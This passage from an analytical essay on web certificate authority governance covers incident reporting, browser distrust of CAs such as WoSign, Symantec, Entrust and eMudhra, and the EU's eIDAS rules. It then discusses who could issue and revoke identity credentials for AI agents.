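Root programs also expect a CA that breaks a rule to publish a report, usually on Mozilla's bug tracker, and to answer questions from anyone who follows the case. Unmitigated Risk's *Introducing the WebPKI Observatory* analyses 1,690 of these incidents from 2014 to 2025. Root programs discovered 52% of them and automated outside tools 14%. CAs discovered only 9%, although they have the best view of their own systems. The data omit any problem that a CA found and fixed without reporting, so their true share may be higher.

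An earlier eMudhra case shows how slow the process can be. In July 2024 the company created two intermediates and two further CA certificates. Chrome's policy required it to disclose new issuing CAs within seven days. According to an incident report on Mozilla Bugzilla, eMudhra took 67 days to disclose the intermediates and 74 to disclose the other certificates. Nobody identified the violation until November 2025.

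Few people do this work. In 2017 Mozilla took part in 79% of the cases in the Observatory's data. By 2025 its share had fallen to 8%, while Chrome's had risen from near zero to only 18%. Microsoft trusts 346 roots, more than any other program, but made no recorded comment on any of the 1,690 incidents. It may have questioned CAs privately, but outsiders couldn't judge how well.

### Three removals

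A root program's strongest sanction is to stop trusting a certificate authority. A single break-in was enough for root programs to remove DigiNotar. Their decisions to remove WoSign, Symantec and Entrust depended more on what they thought of each company.

Industry rules banned new certificates using SHA-1, an ageing hash function, from January 2016. WoSign, a Chinese CA, kept issuing some and backdated them to December 2015. Mozilla's investigation also found that WoSign had secretly bought another CA, StartCom. Unmitigated Risk's *Exploring Browser Distrust* lists backdating, lying and improper issuance among the reasons for WoSign's removal. Of the three cases, this one comes closest to removal over a single breach, because a CA that falsifies dates gives browser makers reason to doubt everything else it signs.

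Symantec, one of the largest CAs in the world, improperly issued certificates over several years, including test certificates for domains it did not control. SSLMate, which sells certificate monitoring, says Symantec also let resellers check who controlled a domain, a practice Comodo had abandoned after an attacker broke into several of its resellers in 2011. Symantec disputed how serious its errors were, but Google and Mozilla concluded that it had not properly supervised the issuing of certificates.

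Google based its case against Entrust on a pattern of compliance failures and on promises to improve that the company had not kept. In 2024, for example, Entrust issued thousands of certificates without a required field and was slow to revoke them. Google did not need to show that anyone had attacked a user with an Entrust certificate.

| | WoSign | Symantec | Entrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reason | Deliberate backdating and concealment | Years of improper issuance | Years of rule violations and unkept promises |
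| Decision | October 2016 | Google's first proposal in March 2017, final plan that summer | June 2024 |
| Treatment of existing certificates in Chrome | Distrusted in steps until September 2017 | Distrusted in two steps, April and October 2018 | Accepted until they expired |
| Disruption | Some owners had to replace valid certificates early | Mozilla postponed its last step because over 1% of the top million sites were not ready | Owners had to find another CA when they renewed |

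*The Past, Present, and Future of the Web's Trust Model* says the industry processed the Entrust removal "without a crisis". SSLMate had expected more disruption than the browser makers intended. Entrust's removal is a poor guide to removing a large CA because Entrust had few sites. W3Techs' *Market share quarterly trends for SSL certificate authorities* (2026) puts Entrust's share of websites at 0.1% in July 2024, just after Google's announcement, although this figure counts all sites equally, regardless of their importance.

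Most removals follow the pattern of Symantec and Entrust. The Observatory attributes 14 of the 16 removals to failures in how the CA managed compliance, and 10 of the 16 followed a documented series of incidents. The median time from first incident to removal was 3.2 years. These classifications involve the author's judgment. They suggest that programs can remove a careless CA before it causes a disaster, but also that users may rely on it for years after warning signs appear.

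Programs can remove a CA without finding a false certificate. In 2022, browser makers dropped TrustCor because it had ties to companies linked to US intelligence and did not satisfactorily answer questions about those ties.

### Removing a CA by date

Removing a root outright breaks every site that depends on it. Chrome now usually sets a cut-off date instead. It rejects certificates first logged after that date and accepts older ones until they expire. Site owners can therefore switch CAs when they next renew, without their visitors seeing a warning.

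Browser makers had already used a cut-off date for WoSign, but Firefox relied on the date inside the certificate, which the CA writes itself. Mozilla therefore had to threaten WoSign with complete removal if it backdated certificates to evade the rule. Chrome's current method uses the signed timestamps from Certificate Transparency logs, so a CA would need a log operator's help to backdate a certificate.

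Google (2024) used this method for Entrust, refusing certificates first logged after 11 November 2024. It did the same to Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock from August 2025. The method also works for routine changes. DigiCert's *Google Chrome Root Removal* (2026) told customers that certificates issued from three of its older roots before 1 July 2026 would remain valid in Chrome until they expired.

Chrome removed one of eMudhra's two roots completely. For the other, Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026) set a cut-off at the end of 16 November 2026. The notice reports no weak key under this second root. Chrome set the cut-off because eMudhra had not answered questions about its handling of keys "in a manner consistent with our expectations", or shown convincingly that the danger was limited to the keys already known to be weak.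 The burden of proof was therefore on the CA to show that it was safe.

eMudhra had already said on 22 October that it would leave the global website certificate business, but a promise to stop is weaker than a rule in the browser. Unmitigated Risk (2024) describes a Brazilian root, ICP-Brasil, that was still issuing certificates months after it had announced it would stop. Chrome also reserved the right to act sooner if new information emerged. In November iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* reported the revocation of eight more eMudhra CAs and Microsoft's decision to withdraw trust.

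However, a cut-off leaves old certificates in use. The last accepted certificate expires about one maximum lifetime after the cut-off date. With today's limit of 200 days, Chrome could accept eMudhra certificates until early June 2027. Under the 47-day limit planned for 2029, the same cut-off would have ended all trust by 2 January 2027. A cut-off also doesn't protect against false certificates logged before it, so Chrome had to block the eight weak keys outright.

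Tools such as curl ignore log timestamps, so they cannot apply the rule and can only keep a root or delete it. The owner of a computer can also override Chrome. If a company has explicitly configured Chrome to trust the eMudhra root, the cut-off does not apply on its machines.

The complete removal caused some disruption. Users reported that two Indian government websites would not load, and both reports were merged into the eMudhra case on Mozilla Bugzilla. India's technology ministry called the effects brief and limited, according to EconoTimes' *India Forms Team to Probe eMudhra’s Weak Certificate Keys* (2026).

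### CAs that are too large to remove

CLOSURE's *How to distrust a CA without any certificate errors* (2025) points out that larger CAs have taken longer to remove, and their removal has been more complicated. By Google's count, Symantec had issued more than 30% of valid certificates at the start of 2015. Today one CA is much larger. The table shows two measures from 2026.

| CA | Share of websites, September | Share of certificates issued |
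|---|---|---|
| Let's Encrypt | 67.5% | 54.5% |
| GlobalSign | 21.8% | Not among the top four |
| Sectigo | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Google Trust Services | Not listed separately | 13.5% |
| Amazon Trust Services | Not listed separately | 9.2% |

The first column comes from W3Techs (2026), and the second from TechnologyChecker's *Certificate Authority Market Share 2026* (2026), a vendor's analysis of public log data. The columns differ partly because W3Techs seems to credit a site to the owner of the root at the top of its chain. GlobalSign has cross-signed Google's roots, so its share in the first column may consist largely of Google's customers.

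Ranking certificate authorities by traffic gives a third order. In Firefox's data on the certificates its users encounter, Google Trust Services came first, DigiCert second and Let's Encrypt third, according to Unmitigated Risk. Let's Encrypt serves many small sites, while DigiCert has a few enormous customers such as Meta.

If browsers stopped accepting new Let's Encrypt certificates, the other CAs would have to issue about 2.2 times as many certificates as they do now. A cut-off date would spread the work over weeks but would not add capacity. Site owners would also need to change their software's settings, which many have not touched since they turned on automatic renewal. A root program would therefore hesitate to remove Let's Encrypt, and break half the web, for conduct that would get a small CA removed. Nothing in Let's Encrypt's record suggests that it has exploited this.

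*Assessing SSL/TLS Certificate Centralization* (2025) observes that the most popular browsers recognise only a limited number of CAs, which contributes to the concentration of certificate supply. Admitting more CAs would make the market less concentrated but would add issuers that can certify any name. Google also judges its own competitors, since it runs both a root program and a large CA. Its decision to distrust P-256 keys affects its own CA most, which is some evidence that it does not simply favour itself.

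### Should states or browsers choose?

The European Union has challenged the browser makers' control. Its electronic identification regulation, eIDAS, defines qualified website certificates, which name the legal entity behind a site. National authorities supervise the companies that issue them. Article 45, as amended in 2024, requires browser makers to recognise these certificates and display the identity in a user-friendly way.

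Supporters argue that people should be able to find out which company runs a website, and that publicly supervised issuers are more accountable than those that answer to private firms. Otherwise, a few companies, most of them American, can end a European CA's business by removing it from their lists of trusted CAs. That concern has some basis, since a CA removed by Chrome cannot appeal to an independent body.

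Critics, including Mozilla and hundreds of security researchers, fear that a government could use an issuer it controls to intercept its citizens' connections, and that browsers would have to keep trusting the issuer. Unmitigated Risk says that Article 45 would repeat the weakness of Microsoft's permissive list, this time by law and across Europe, and that many of the bodies that assess qualified issuers have little expertise in certificates. It also questions the benefit to users, because a displayed company name can mislead, as the second "Stripe, Inc" did.

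The dispute depends partly on what "recognise" means. The regulation's preamble says the duty leaves browser makers free to secure connections with the technology they think best. On this reading, a browser could display the legal identity from a qualified certificate but use its own list of roots to secure the connection. A government could then make a browser display a misleading name, but it could not use the certificate to intercept traffic.

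If recognition also meant accepting the issuer for secure connections, removals like Entrust's would become much harder. The regulation lets browser makers take precautions when they have substantiated concerns about a security breach involving an identified certificate. They must report their concerns and end the precautions if the supervisory authority decides the certificate may keep its status. A break-in like DigiNotar's would probably qualify, but years of late reports and poor answers, the kind of conduct behind most removals, might not.

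Separating the two decisions would be better, because a state is well placed to confirm a company's legal name, while a browser maker can respond within hours to a threat against its users.

### Who would vouch for agents

AI agents have no equivalent of Chrome's list of trusted certificate authorities (CAs), and several groups want to issue or recognise agents' credentials. Many proposals still rely on the web's CAs.

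Malkapuram and colleagues propose a signed version of the agent card, a file in which an agent using the A2A protocol describes itself. They compute the agent's identifier as

agent ID = SHA-256(public key ‖ provider's domain ‖ time)

The agent signs this identifier and its list of skills with its private key. Another agent downloads the card from the provider's website, recomputes the hash and checks the signature.

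These checks prove that the card is consistent and that its creator holds the key, but not that the domain's owner made it, because anyone can put another company's domain into the hash. That assurance has to come from the certificate of the website that serves the card. An attacker with a false certificate for the provider's domain who could intercept the connection could deliver a card with his own key, and every check would succeed. The signature also covers the agent's claimed skills but does not show that the agent has them.

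The table compares this design with other possible issuers.

| Proposal | Who vouches for the agent | Who could remove a bad issuer |
|---|---|---|
| Signed agent card | The provider, through its website | The programs that choose website CAs |
| Agent Name Service | A registration authority that checks domain control | Whoever decides which authorities count |
| Authenticated delegation | An OpenID provider | Each service that accepts its tokens |
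| Payment network | The network that registers the agent | The network itself |

The Agent Name Service logs each registration publicly. In 2025, GoDaddy, which sells domain names and certificates, announced a registry based on it. Tying agents to domains makes technical sense because companies already have domains and CAs already know how to check them, but it would also give GoDaddy more to sell. A CA that loses income as free certificates spread also has a financial reason to claim that every agent needs a certificate, whether or not the certificate would stop a fraudulent payment.

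Visa and Mastercard also announced schemes in 2025 to register shopping agents, so that merchants can distinguish them from unknown bots. The networks already have rules for fraud and can cut off a participant quickly. But each network would write the rules, admit the agents and earn money from their purchases, so it would have a reason to tolerate a company with a poor record if that company's agents bought a lot.

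Public bodies are more likely to write standards than to choose issuers. NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on agent identity and authorization in February 2026. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, maintains X.509, the standard behind web certificates. Either body could define what an agent's credential must contain. But X.509 has never determined which CAs a browser accepts, and a standard for agents would not determine which issuers to trust either.

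### A private root or a shared list

A private root avoids most of these disputes for agents that work only inside one company. The company decides who gets a credential, and it can remove an issuer without asking anyone. If its tokens last ten minutes, any from a removed issuer expire soon after the cut-off date, but agents must be able to get new tokens from another issuer in time.

But the company would then have to police itself, and the Observatory's data suggest that issuers are bad at finding their own mistakes. At a minimum, the team that reviews the issuer should be separate from the team that runs it and have the power to shut it off.

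Between companies, each can register its partners' keys directly. This suits a firm with a few dozen suppliers, but it grows quickly across an industry. If 1,000 companies all trade with one another, they need

1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500

separate exchanges of keys. With a shared issuer, they need only 1,000 enrolments, but all of them then depend on whoever decides that the issuer is fit to continue.

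A single customer has little power over such an issuer. Suppose most of the company's suppliers get their certificates from one issuer, which has begun to answer questions badly. If the company refuses that issuer's certificates, it can no longer verify most of its invoices, while the issuer loses almost nothing. A browser maker can discipline a CA because it controls the CA's access to hundreds of millions of users. Large buyers could gain similar influence by adopting a common list of trusted issuers, publishing incidents, and letting a group that doesn't run an issuer remove issuers from the list. They would need to agree on this early, because once most suppliers use the same issuer, removing it would stop the buyers' own payments.
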